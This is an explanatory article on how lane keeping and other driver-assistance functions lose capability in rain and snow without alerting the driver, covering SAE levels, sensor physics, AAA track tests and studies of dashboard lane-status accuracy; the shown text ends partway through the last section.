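# Driver assistance that fails silently in rain and snow: what the sensors lose, what the car notices and what the driver is told

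## What is a silent failure in driver assistance?

Driver-assistance functions steer, brake or warn based on what a car's sensors detect from the road. Rain, snow, fog, glare and dirt reduce what the sensors detect. A silent failure is a loss of capability without a timely, noticeable alert to the driver.

In a hypothetical example, a car is doing 110 km/h on a motorway in light rain with lane centring switched on. The system makes small steering corrections, and a green lane icon is lit on the dashboard. As the rain gets heavier and lorries throw up spray, the camera behind the windscreen picks up less of the white lines. The car begins to drift, but the icon stays green and no chime sounds. If the car moves sideways at 0.3 metres a second, and is 1.9 metres wide and in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it reaches the line in under three seconds, after travelling about 80 metres. The driver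 learns of the drift by watching the road or from the rumble strip.

### The functions, and who is responsible for what

Lane departure warning sounds a tone or shakes the wheel when the car nears a marking, but leaves the steering to the driver. Lane keeping assistance (LKA) steers the car back when it drifts towards a marking. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls LKA a standard function on most new passenger vehicles in the United States. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, and some makers and studies call this LKA too. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking brakes when a collision is imminent.

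A driver can feel lane centring through the wheel, so they may notice when it stops because the sensors have lost the road. But lane departure warning, LKA and emergency braking rarely act, so the driver can't tell from their inactivity alone whether they are working normally or can't see.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, is the usual basis for dividing responsibility between driver and car. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A function is above Level 0 only if it does part of the driving on a sustained basis. Lane departure warning, LKA and emergency braking fall outside the scheme because they only warn or intervene briefly, and the driver still does all of the driving. Adaptive cruise control or lane centring alone is Level 1. Using both together is Level 2, or partial automation.

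| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Car does one of the two | Car does both | Car does both |
| Watching the road and reacting to it | Driver | Driver | Car |
| Judging whether conditions still suit the function | Driver | Driver | Car |
| Taking over | Driver, at any moment | Driver, at any moment | Person in the driver's seat, when the car asks |

At Level 3 the car must ask the driver to take over in good time, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. J3016 compares this request to a fire alarm, which a person can notice without watching it. Level 3 requires only that kind of receptiveness. A driver using adaptive cruise control at Level 1 must watch both the road and the system, without waiting for an alert. SAE International (2021) summarized this for the public in a one-page chart: "You must constantly supervise these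 support features".

On a strict reading, then, the car in the rain stayed within its assigned role. *Levels of Automation*, a page from the US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". On this view, silence is not a failure, because nobody promised the driver a warning.

A driver can supervise the car's position in the lane but not its perception of the lane, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, is invisible from the driver's seat. The lane-detection status on the dashboard is the main explicit report of that perception. If the status is wrong, the driver's first evidence is the drift itself, and by then part of the three seconds has gone. J3016 does not settle whether such silence is a defect, because SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal and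 the document imposes no requirements on any system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, plainly thinks it can be at Level 2. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about its partial automation system, Full Self-Driving, defines the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

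### Outside the design limits, with nothing broken

Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which its maker designed it to work. Weather, light, road type, region, time of day and the presence of lane markings can all be part of it. A feature has a single ODD however many conditions go into it, and it works as designed only while all of them hold. One of SAE International's examples is an adaptive cruise control meant for motorways in fair weather. (LKA and emergency braking have no ODD in the strict SAE sense, since they sit outside the taxonomy. They have design limits all the same.)

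Such a boundary is easy to define but hard to detect from a moving car. In spray, the condition "clearly visible lane markings" can be met, fail and be met again within a kilometre. In J3016's example of a Level 3 feature, the car handles a brief loss of the lines by using other means, such as a digital map or the path of the vehicle in front. If the loss lasts longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. All Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor their own ODD and enforce its limits. Under J3016, Level 1 and 2 features are not expected to do this, so lane centring may keep steering well outside its ODD, and the driver has to judge where the limit is.

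The system in the rain fails even though none of its parts has broken. The camera delivers images, the wiring carries them and the software runs as written. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) calls this a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency can lie in the specification, for instance if nobody wrote down what the steering should do when spray hides one of the two lane lines. It can also lie in performance, as when the camera and its software cannot tell white paint from the shine of wet asphalt.

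Broken hardware and programming errors are covered by a separate series of standards, ISO 26262, which assumes the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make the car depart from it. ISO 21448 covers systems that behave hazardously without such faults, and ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly as the first cause. The circumstances that expose an insufficiency are called "triggering conditions". In the motorway drive, the heavy rain is the triggering condition, the poor lane-finding is the insufficiency and the drift is the hazardous behaviour. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. ISO 21448 applies to emergency intervention systems as well as to SAE Levels 1 to 5.

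Degradation is a loss of sensing or perception performance that the environment causes without breaking any part. It is much harder for a car to detect than a broken part. J3016 gives the example of a Level 1 steering feature whose camera fails. A malfunction message appears and the feature switches itself off at the same moment. But a working camera whose view is filled with grey spray still sends an image, so it passes that kind of check. To detect degradation, the car has to assess what the image shows as well as whether it arrived.

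J3016 reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions and expressly excludes temporary lapses in Level 1 and 2 features that come from inherent design limits. Under that definition, a silent failure in rain is often not a system failure. The term "silent failure" still makes sense from the driver's point of view, because the car has lost a capability it had a minute ago.

### Three kinds of silence

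A car can mistake a tar seam shining in the wet, a rut in the slush or the edge of a snowbank for a lane marking and steer by it. The wheel feels normal because the steering itself is working. Degradation detection may also miss the error, because software that has found a line, even a false one, may not report that the real marking is missing.

A car can also stop steering without an alert that the driver notices. The only alert may be a small icon that turns from green to grey, and a driver peering through heavy rain is unlikely to be looking at it. On a straight road, the car may keep going straight for a few seconds after it stops steering, so the driver gets no immediate cue from the wheel either. ISO calls the resulting state mode confusion, gives the example of a driver who thinks a function is active when it is not, and notes that it can lead directly to a hazard.

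Finally, the displayed status can show that all is well when it is not. Yang and colleagues looked for this false all-clear in recordings from production cars by picking out the seconds when the dashboard status read "detected" but a separate windscreen-camera system had low confidence in the same lane lines. In their selected sample of difficult driving, the status missed about half of the degraded seconds. A false all-clear need not end in a drift, because the driver may be steering anyway, but it gives the driver a reason to trust the car more than the conditions justify.

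These failures can occur together. The motorway drive certainly involves a false all-clear, plus either a wrong picture or an unannounced stop, and the driver cannot tell which. The difference matters to an engineer because a louder chime would help if the steering assistance had stopped, but not if the car was following a false line it had never flagged. A failure can be silent because the car doesn't detect the degradation, or because it detects it but doesn't warn the driver.

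### "Fail-silent" means something else

A silent failure is easily confused with "fail-silent", a term from dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines dependability as covering reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. In this field, a fail-silent component is one that stops producing output when it becomes faulty. Designers often want this, because other parts of the system can detect that messages have stopped and switch to a backup or raise an alarm. A component that keeps sending plausible but wrong values is much harder to guard against.

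Laprie's classification of failures helps separate two meanings of "silent". It treats the form of a failure (wrong content, wrong timing, a halt or erratic behaviour) separately from whether the failure is signalled. "Fail-silent" describes a failure's form, whereas a silent failure in driver assistance is one that is not signalled. A car with a fail-silent lane camera could therefore alert its driver promptly. When the lane data stop, the steering computer detects the gap and a chime sounds. If the steering itself goes fail-silent and no alert follows, the failure is silent in both senses.

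### Counting the silences

To compare one car's warnings with another's, a tester needs to sort each moment of driving by whether perception was degraded and whether the system reported degradation. The following example does this for 100 seconds of difficult driving. The numbers are made up, but their proportions are close to those that Yang and colleagues estimated for the production cars in their sample.

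| | Reported as degraded | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Degraded** | 6 (true reports) | 7 (silence) | 13 |
| **Not degraded** | 14 (false alerts) | 73 (rightly quiet) | 87 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of degraded moments that the system reports, here 6 of 13, or 46%. The other 7 are silent failures. Specificity is the share of moments without degradation in which the system reports none, here 73 of 87, or 84%. Positive predictive value is the share of degradation reports that are true, here 6 of 20, or 30%, so 14 of the 20 warnings the driver sees are false.

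A single accuracy score would be misleading here. The system in the table is right in 79 seconds out of 100, but a dashboard that always showed the green icon would be right in 87, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity alone is just as misleading, since a car that warned constantly would miss nothing. Setting a given detector to warn more readily generally raises its sensitivity but also produces more false alerts.

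Positive predictive value also depends on how common degradation is. If the same system runs for 1,000 seconds of easier driving, again with 13 degraded seconds, it still makes 6 true reports. But at the same specificity it now makes about 159 false alerts, so fewer than 4 reports in 100 are true. A predictive value measured in bad weather is therefore a poor guide to how often reports will be true over a year of driving, and Yang and colleagues caution that theirs would be lower in routine driving.

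Filling in a table of this kind requires knowing when perception was truly degraded. Nobody has a second-by-second record of that for production cars, so researchers have to estimate it. The table also doesn't show the order in which the seconds came. Seven silent seconds scattered through a drive may do no harm, but seven in a row are more than twice what the drifting car in the rain needs to reach the line.

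## How do rain and snow degrade cameras, radar and lidar?

Lane-keeping assistance relies mainly on a camera behind the windscreen. Many cars also carry radar, which sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, and a few carry lidar, which does the same with laser pulses, but neither does much to find painted lines. According to *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), a report from the American motoring club AAA, lane-keeping systems track the markings with one or more cameras, and carmakers seldom use lidar for this. Raj, Senske and Fletcher (2025), in *Machine Vision Approach to Retroreflectivity Measurements*, a report for Florida's transport department, still describe cameras as the primary sensor for the job.

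### From the windscreen to the steering wheel

*The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (Li, Bamminger and colleagues, 2023) tested a Mobileye camera that updates about every 50 milliseconds. A car at 110 km/h travels about a metre and a half in that time.

Software then looks for the markings in each picture. *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques* (Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional method: a filter measures how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, a threshold keeps the steepest changes as edges, and a fitting step joins the edges into a line or curve. Neural networks learn their own features instead, and the features used in off-the-shelf systems are undisclosed. Both methods need the paint to look different from the road.

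The next step turns the lines in the picture into a lane estimate in metres. A common form for each marking is

y(x) = y₀ + θx + ½κx²

where y is the sideways position of the marking at a distance x ahead, y₀ is its position beside the car, θ is the angle between the car and the lane, and κ is the curvature. From the left and right markings the software plans a path for the car to follow. A controller compares the path with the car's actual motion, and the electric motor in the power steering applies the torque.

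Rain and snow do nearly all their damage to sensing at the first step, and the resulting errors carry through to every later step. Suppose the camera can follow a lane line for only 20 metres instead of 60. At 110 km/h, the car covers those 20 metres in about two thirds of a second. If the fitted line is 10 centimetres off at 20 metres, extending it in a straight line from the car puts it 30 centimetres off at 60 metres. The planner still gets a lane, but a less accurate one.

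Dashed lines have gaps even in sunshine, so the software has to keep estimating the lane's position when the camera briefly sees no paint. To help with this, the 2018 car that Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack (2021) drove for *Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* combined its camera with an odometer and a unit that measures acceleration and heading. Bridging the gaps keeps the steering smooth, but it can also delay a change in steering when the camera stops detecting the markings. The car's lane data showed only whether it had detected no marking, the left one, the right one or both, not how good the detection was.

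### Drops on the glass, scattering in the air

A raindrop on the windscreen bends light like a small lens. It sits a few centimetres from a camera focused on the distant road, so it appears as a blurred patch in the image. It can smear the edge of a lane marking or spread headlight glare across it. The wiper clears the drops, but new ones gather before the next stroke. At 110 km/h with one stroke a second, the car travels about 30 metres between strokes. A camera focused on the glass can detect the drops, but *A Review of Detection and Removal of Raindrops in Automotive Vision Systems* (2021) describes one such device that can't also serve as a lane camera.

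Even through clean glass, the camera has to look through the rain in the air. Drops scatter some of the light from the road out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it. Koschmieder's model, which Li and colleagues use for this, gives the brightness I that the camera records:

I = J·exp(−βd) + A·[1 − exp(−βd)]

J is the brightness the same patch of road would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the rain or fog itself, and d is the distance. The extinction coefficient β is the rate at which light disappears per metre. For paint and asphalt at the same distance the second term is identical, so it cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other. What remains is the contrast law:

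C = C₀·exp(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast in clear air and C is the contrast that reaches the camera. Visibility V is the distance at which contrast has dropped to a threshold, here 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, V is about 3/β.

When visibility is 200 metres, β is 0.015 per metre and a marking 40 metres ahead keeps about 55% of its contrast, or exp(−0.6). When visibility is 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre and the same marking keeps about 9%, or exp(−2.4), while a marking 10 metres ahead keeps about 55%. The camera therefore loses the far end of the line first, which leaves it with the short stretch in the earlier example.

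These percentages are a little high. The law is exact for the difference in brightness between paint and asphalt, but a detector often divides that difference by the brightness of the asphalt. On a grey day the rain is usually brighter than the road, so it also lightens the asphalt in the picture. If the rain is twice as bright as the asphalt, the 55% becomes 38% and the 9% becomes about 5%. Software can amplify a faint line, but this also amplifies the noise in the picture.

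The law covers only scattering in the air, not the added effects of drops on the glass, water on the paint and reflections from the road. It fits even spray badly, because as written it assumes the same β all the way to the marking, while a lorry throws up a dense cloud with clearer air beyond it. A cloud 10 metres deep, with a visibility of 30 metres inside it, leaves at most 37% of the contrast, even if the air beyond it is clear. The cloud may thin or double within a few seconds. Biermeier and colleagues list swirling spray among the conditions in which researchers still need to test how well machines can detect markings.

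### Wet paint at night

At night the camera depends on the car's headlights. Road markings contain small glass or ceramic beads that send light back towards its source, an effect called retroreflection. Engineers measure it in millicandelas per lux per square metre, and a higher number means the line looks brighter in the headlights.

Water bends light differently from air, so a reflective bead in a lane marking no longer focuses light as designed when a film of water covers it. According to *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019), an SAE paper on lane departure warning, a conventional marking under water sends much of the light away from the camera, which lowers the contrast at longer viewing distances. A study for the Virginia Department of Transportation gives the same explanation for why human drivers lose sight of wet lines.

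Inspecting road markings when they are dry won't reliably identify those that reflect poorly when wet. Wet retroreflectivity correlates only weakly with dry retroreflectivity and deteriorates differently over time, according to *Human Factors Assessment of Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity*. For human drivers, researchers recommend a wet retroreflectivity of at least 200 for new wet-weather markings and at least 50 throughout their life, according to the Roads & Bridges trade-magazine article *Wet Retroreflective Pavement Markings Can Help Prevent Crashes*.

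Biermeier and colleagues measured the loss for a camera behind the windscreen and a lidar on the roof, on nine 100-metre stretches of a German motorway. They photographed the road every 10 metres and analysed the markings 10 to 30 metres ahead. The rain on the wet night was light, about 1 millimetre an hour. They compared flat white markings with structured ones, whose texture of more than 2 millimetres lets water drain. One of the four authors works for a company that makes marking materials.

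| Night-time average | Flat, dry | Flat, wet | Structured, dry | Structured, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera contrast | 4.98 | 1.16 | 4.87 | 3.98 |
| Edge sharpness | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| Edge separability | 22.5 | 1.2 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| Lidar contrast | 3.19 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.79 |

Contrast here is the difference in brightness between the marking and the road, divided by the brightness of the road. Edge separability is a stricter measure. A value above 1 means that a single threshold can pick up 80% of the marking's edge pixels while rejecting 99% of the other edges on the road. On the wet night, four of the six flat white markings scored below 1, while all eight structured ones scored above 1. All four samples of the yellow tape in the roadworks also scored below 1.

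The flat markings lost 77% of their contrast but 93% of their edge sharpness, because water blurs the edges in the picture. Contrast alone can therefore be misleading. The flat markings had more contrast on the wet night than on a dry day (1.16 against 0.67), but their edges were about ten times sharper by day. Wet asphalt also reflects like a mirror, and in one of the night pictures the reflection of a traffic sign produced edges that a detector could mistake for a marking, which could lead the car to steer by it.

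*Optimizing Lane Departure Warning System towards AI-Centered Autonomous Vehicles* (Jeong, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports a Korean track test of a commercial lane camera with Mobileye's EyeQ5 processor. The test car drove at 60 km/h through a tunnel with artificial rain, over road markings ground down to imitate wear. By day the camera recognised the lines in every run, even in rain of 40 millimetres an hour. At night, its recognition rate for white lines worn to a retroreflectivity of 142 was 70% at 20 millimetres an hour and less than 50% at 40. For lines worn to 104, the rates were 50% and less than 30%. For white lines at 253 or above, the rate was 100% throughout.

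Each condition had only ten runs, so these percentages are rough. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The pattern is still hard to attribute to chance, because recognition fell as the rain got heavier and as the lines got more worn.

Rain affects lane cameras less on good roads. Storsæter and colleagues cite a Swedish test by Lundkvist and Fors, in which a Volvo S80's lane departure warning detected about 99% of the markings on primary roads by day, wet or dry, and on dry nights, but 92% on wet nights. On some secondary roads, detection was very low on wet nights, which the Swedish researchers blamed on poor contrast and markings without retroreflective material. However, Storsæter and colleagues also mention machine-vision systems that did better on wet nights than on wet days. Streetlights and other cars' headlights can also change the result.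 How hard it is raining is therefore a poor guide to what a lane camera can find, and drizzle at night on worn, flat paint may be worse than a downpour at noon.

### What radar and lidar keep in the rain

Radar copes with rain far better than a camera does, mainly because of its wavelength. Automotive radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are tiny by comparison and hardly disturb them. Raindrops, at roughly 0.5 to 5 millimetres across, do scatter and absorb some of the signal. Leaving aside reflections off the road, the power of the echo follows

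P ∝ exp(−2γr)/r⁴

where r is the distance to the target and γ grows with the rainfall. The factor of 2 is there because the wave crosses the rain on the way out and again on the way back. Rain also sends back an echo of its own. As the beam widens with distance it takes in more drops, so the target's echo gets weaker relative to the rain's, by a factor of four for each doubling of the distance. Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which rain of 150 millimetres an hour, an extreme cloudburst, cut radar's range to 45% of normal.

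Lidar uses near-infrared light with a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, so rain and fog scatter it much as they scatter visible light. The light also has to pass through the rain twice, on the way out and on the way back. With the extinction coefficients from the contrast example, a pulse travelling to a marking 40 metres ahead and back keeps about 30% of its strength at 200-metre visibility and less than 1% at 50-metre visibility. At night, the light from headlights makes the same round trip before it reaches a camera. Unlike an ordinary camera, lidar can use distance to filter out many of the echoes from nearby drops.

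Li and colleagues tested the three sensors at an outdoor rain plant in St. Valentin, Austria, which sprays a 100-metre stretch of track at 25 or 100 millimetres an hour. In 278 valid runs, a car with a Mobileye camera, a Continental radar and a 16-beam RoboSense lidar followed, approached and was overtaken by other cars. They compared each sensor's measurements of the other cars' sideways positions with those of a reference system on the roof. In the table, the spread is the width of the range containing the middle half of the errors, and all values are in metres.

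| | Day, dry | Day, 100 mm/h | Night, dry | Night, 25 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, average error | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.064 | 0.088 |
| Camera, spread | 0.154 | 0.238 | 0.140 | 0.171 |
| Radar, average error | 0.453 | 0.507 | 0.458 | 0.545 |
| Radar, spread | 0.334 | 0.359 | 0.320 | 0.328 |
| Lidar, average error | 0.015 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| Lidar, spread | 0.222 | 0.378 | 0.172 | 0.248 |

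In heavy rain by day, the spread grew by about 70% for lidar and 55% for the camera, but only 7% for radar. Lidar's average error rose almost fivefold. The camera's rose by about a centimetre, which means little because the reference system was accurate only to about 3 centimetres sideways. The camera's largest average error, 11 centimetres, came on a wet road by day with no rain falling, which Li and colleagues attributed to reflections and glare.

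A camera can track the car ahead quite well in rain that has already hidden the lane line beside it, so the camera's small errors in these tests are not good evidence for lane keeping. The targets were cars, which are large and stand upright. The wipers were running, and the night runs had good artificial lighting. The wet stretch was too short to show how rain affects a long view. The averages also leave out any cars the camera missed, because a sensor produces a position error only when it reports a position.

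Rain barely affected the radar, but radar still can't replace the camera for finding lane markings. The markings are thin layers of paint on a flat surface, and according to AAA's report, radar can't detect variations on such a surface. Radar's sideways position error is also too large, because the average of half a metre would use up most of the 0.8 metres on either side of a 1.9-metre car in a 3.5-metre lane. Over the full range of distances in the Austrian tests, the average error grew to almost 1.5 metres. Radar can show where the vehicle in front is going and how far away a guardrail is, which may help a car stay on the road for a while, but the vehicle in front may be changing lanes.

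Lidar can also detect painted markings, because the beads reflect laser light too. On the German motorway, lidar contrast for flat white markings on a dry day was 3.33, about five times the camera's. In the wet-night measurements, lidar lost that advantage, with a contrast of 0.67 for flat markings against the camera's 1.16. Structured markings did little to help the lidar. As a backup to the camera, this kind of lidar would help most in dry conditions, day or night, and least on wet nights, when the camera has trouble detecting markings.

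### Snow hides the line and draws new ones

Rain makes road markings harder to see, and settled snow can hide them completely. Cameras and lidar then measure the surface of the snow. Radar penetrates dry snow better, but it can't detect painted markings even on a bare road.

Even a thin layer of snow can make white road markings hard to detect, because they stand out by being brighter than the road. Suppose the paint reflects 60% of the light and the asphalt 15%, which gives a contrast of 3. If a dusting of snow raises the road's reflectance to 50%, the contrast drops to 0.2, even in clear air. In the contrast law, snow on the road lowers C₀ and falling snow raises β.

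A camera system can also mistake tyre tracks in snow for lane markings. Passing wheels clear two dark strips along the road, each a little wider than a typical 15-centimetre marking, with sharp edges that an edge detector will pick up. The detector could reject dark strips on a bright background, since paint should be brighter than the road, but the snow left between the tracks forms a bright strip on a dark background. It could also check the spacing, because a car's wheel tracks are about 1.6 metres apart and a lane is usually at least 3 metres wide. That check is less reliable when several vehicles have taken slightly different lines, or when the camera has found only one edge.

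*SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) measures how snow affects camera-based lane detection, using 80,000 computer-generated pictures of German rural roads. The pictures show three levels of snow: a wet road with visible markings and white surroundings, a road with tyre tracks and partly covered markings, and a fully covered road. A neural network called SCNN scored 0.92 for lane accuracy in summer. In the baseline tests, its score fell to 0.56 at the lowest snow level, where the markings were still visible, and to 0.04 on the fully covered road. Another network, UFLD, fell only from 0.82 to 0.62 on the covered road, presumably because it could place the lines from the overall shape of the scene.

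Training on snowy images brought SCNN back to 0.85 on covered roads without roadside posts, which suggests that much of the loss came from the lack of snow in its earlier training data. Gamerdinger and colleagues point out that the usual training collections contain almost no snow-covered roads. But synthetic roads are tidier than real ones, and a network trained to draw a lane on a blank white surface is only estimating where the lane is. Roadside posts could also indicate lane position.

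In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five car detectors on lidar recordings from real snowfall in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Echoes from snowflakes made up between 0.69% and 28.34% of the lidar points in a frame, and 8.97% on average. All five detectors unexpectedly did better as that share rose, and a second set of recordings from Canada, with a different lidar, showed the same trend.

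The flakes did hurt detection in the Michigan data, where filtering them out improved Yang and Bos's detection score by an average of 6.72%. Filtering made almost no difference in the Canadian data. But cars in the snowier frames returned more points, which outweighed the noise, probably because there was snow on the cars. Smooth paint reflects a slanting laser beam away from the sensor, while snow scatters it in all directions, including back to the sensor. Snow also makes the car bigger. Earlier researchers had measured drops of up to 50% in vehicle detection under heavy snow, but Yang and Bos object that those researchers mixed data from different lidars.

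The Michigan result is about cars, and Yang and Bos don't claim that it holds for pedestrians. The same layer of snow has the opposite effect on lane markings, because it covers them. A test that scores a sensor on the vehicles it detects in snow could therefore give a reassuring result for a car that can't locate its lane.

Slush and ice can also block the sensors. A windscreen camera shares the driver's wipers and defroster, but a frozen patch in front of the lens still blurs the whole view. Radar usually sits low at the front of the car, behind a plastic cover that collects slush and often has no wiper. Dry snow on the cover does little harm, but liquid water absorbs radio waves strongly at these frequencies, and Li and colleagues note that even a film of water can cause considerable losses. Snow on a radar cover can therefore become more of a problem as it starts to melt. Winter also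 damages sensors more slowly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists seals corroded by salt and humidity, which let moisture into the sensor.

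## How do production systems behave in bad conditions, and what does the dashboard say?

### Water on the glass, dry paint on the road

Sensor tests measure what a camera loses in rain, but not how the car then steers. AAA tested this in December 2020 on closed streets at a speedway in Fontana, California, and published the results in October 2021. It used four 2020-model crossovers: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. These cars are several model years old, so the results are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would do.

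A pump in the cargo area fed a nozzle that sprayed the whole windscreen with 1 litre of water a minute, while the wipers ran at medium speed. As a rough estimate, a windscreen of 1.2 square metres collects that much at 72 km/h in rain of 20 millimetres an hour. The test driver set the cruise control to 45 mph (72 km/h), switched on the lane keeping and loosened their grip on the wheel. The lane was nearly straight, 3.7 metres wide and 580 metres long, with a solid white line on the right and a broken one on the left. Driving its full length took about 29 seconds. Each car made four runs with a clean, dry windscreen and four with the spray. If a car left the lane, AAA ended the run and counted it as valid.

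The car crossed a lane marking in 11 of the 16 spray runs (69%). Six of those runs ended early because the car had left the lane. The car must have completed the other five, presumably after putting a wheel over the line and coming back. The table counts only the runs that ended early. Its middle column comes from a further set of runs, in which AAA stamped a mixture of dirt and insects on the glass in front of the camera.

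| Runs in which the car left its lane | Clean and dry | Dirty windscreen | Spray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Volkswagen Tiguan | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The 69% is hard to interpret because AAA's report gives no total for line crossings in the dry runs. Early exits can be compared, and they rose from one in the dry runs to six in the spray runs. Four of the six were by the Tiguan, which finished every dry run and no spray run. The Enclave weaved from side to side even when dry, which AAA does not count as a flaw in itself, and the spray made the swings wider and more frequent. In the spray, the Santa Fe kept further left than usual for the first half of the lane, then drove much as it had when dry. AAA judged the effect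 of the dirt to be minimal. The early exits give no reason to disagree, since there were two with dirt and one without, but AAA did not test a denser pattern of dirt.

AAA also tested automatic emergency braking by driving the cars at a soft dummy car standing in the lane. It dropped the Tiguan's results after finding that the Tiguan brakes on radar alone, which the spray never touched. AAA reported collisions in 17% of spray runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h), against none and 17% in the dry. The whole increase comes from the RAV4. At the lower speed it hit the dummy in both of its spray runs, and AAA then stopped to avoid damaging the car. The 17% for spray at that speed appears to include the two runs AAA skipped, since two of the ten runs it made ended in a collision. At the higher speed the RAV4 hit the dummy in three of four spray runs, once at 22 mph, after avoiding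 it in all four dry runs. The Enclave had one light collision with the spray and two collisions without it, and the Santa Fe had none. No car hit the dummy with dirt on the glass.

One of the RAV4's collisions shows that the warning and the automatic braking can fail separately. The forward collision warning came about 24 metres from the dummy, as it had in the dry, but the car did not begin to brake until it was 7 metres away, compared with about 18 in the dry.

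The key evidence on whether these systems fail silently is one sentence in AAA's press release *Rained Out*. According to the release, some systems may give an alert or switch themselves off in extreme situations, but the tested conditions "provided no such alert or warning". This must mean a warning about the weather or the sensors, since AAA timed the collision warnings. AAA could have detected one, because it had fitted each car with a light sensor and a microphone to record alerts. But the full report does not mention whether any such warning appeared, and the release does not specify whether a small lane icon changed colour while the car drifted.

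AAA has since made the point more generally in an undated advice page for motorists. *Will Your Driver Assistance Systems Fail in the Rain or Snow?* says that drivers cannot know the weather has compromised these functions until the functions deactivate. It includes a first-person account of using adaptive cruise control in a 2019 Subaru Impreza in near-standstill traffic. When washer fluid hit the windscreen, the car sped up towards the vehicle in front. This is an anecdote, but it is consistent with the camera briefly losing its target and the system treating the road as clear.

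The 2021 test isolated the effect of drops on the windscreen. According to the release, the water never reached the road or the tyres, so the paint kept its dry contrast, the asphalt did not shine, and there was no falling rain or lorry spray between the camera and the line. AAA also tested only by day and avoided low sun. The lack of wet paint is the most serious of these gaps, because a film of water can remove most of a flat marking's contrast at night. These gaps probably made the test easier than real rain, but it was harder in another respect, because a driver who barely holds the wheel is not supervising as partial automation requires. The 69% describes cars left to steer themselves for half a minute and is not a rate of lane departures in traffic.

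### Recordings from ordinary cars

Lane keeping has since become common enough for researchers to study on public roads without special vehicles. In the United States, it came on 1.4% of model year 2015 vehicles and 86.3% of model year 2023 vehicles, according to figures Yang and colleagues cite from the research organisation MITRE.

In *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) recorded rental cars around Tampa, Florida, from the summer of 2024. They chose the area partly for its sudden thunderstorms. They fitted each windscreen with a comma 3X, an aftermarket device with its own camera and lane-finding software, openpilot. The device can steer some cars, but the researchers used it only to log its view of the lane and the messages on the car's internal network. The first release of the data held more than 130 hours of driving. In good conditions the cars mostly stayed within about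 15 centimetres of the lane centre.

Wang and colleagues describe a downpour in which rain and standing water made the car's lane detection very weak. The car strayed more than a metre to the right, and lane keeping disengaged about 3.5 seconds into the sequence. A 1.9-metre car centred in a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side, so it would have been over the line. The driver slowed because the view was blurred. Wang and colleagues call the scenario common in their recordings but give no count, and their account of this case doesn't mention what the dashboard showed.

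A second paper from the project, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examined moments when a car was more than 25 centimetres off centre or its lane keeping disengaged. The leading factors were faded markings, low contrast between paint and pavement, and sharp curves. In a statistical model that predicted failures from the conditions, curvature and markings mattered most, followed by weather and lighting. But faded paint combined with bad weather or poor light made failure considerably more likely.

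That ranking is weaker evidence about rain than it seems. A condition that is rare in the recordings can explain only a few of the failures, even if it nearly always causes one. Much of the driving was in Florida, where drivers meet faded paint and curves every day but a storm lasts an hour. Wang and colleagues name spray from other vehicles and snow lying on the lines as causes of lost detection, and their recordings include heavy snow, but they give no separate failure rate for either, so a driver in Minnesota can learn little from the ranking about driving in February.

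Both papers deal with how well the cars found and held the lane. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used recordings from the same project to examine whether the dashboard reported this accurately.

### Does the lane display follow the road?

Yang and colleagues used the difficult part of the OpenLKA collection, about 82 hours of one-minute clips from 41 vehicle models. Only 16 models broadcast the lane status on the car's network in a form that outsiders can decode, and screening removed three of those, including the Toyota Alphard, whose status never changed. If the Alphard really does always show the same status, and the decoding was not at fault, leaving it out improved the average.

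After further screening, the sample held 39,800 seconds, or about 11 hours. Eight Toyota and Lexus models contributed 16,605 seconds, four Hyundai models 18,744, and one Honda model 4,451. Yang and colleagues kept only seconds in which the car was moving faster than about 11 km/h, was not changing lanes, and was showing its own status rather than openpilot's.

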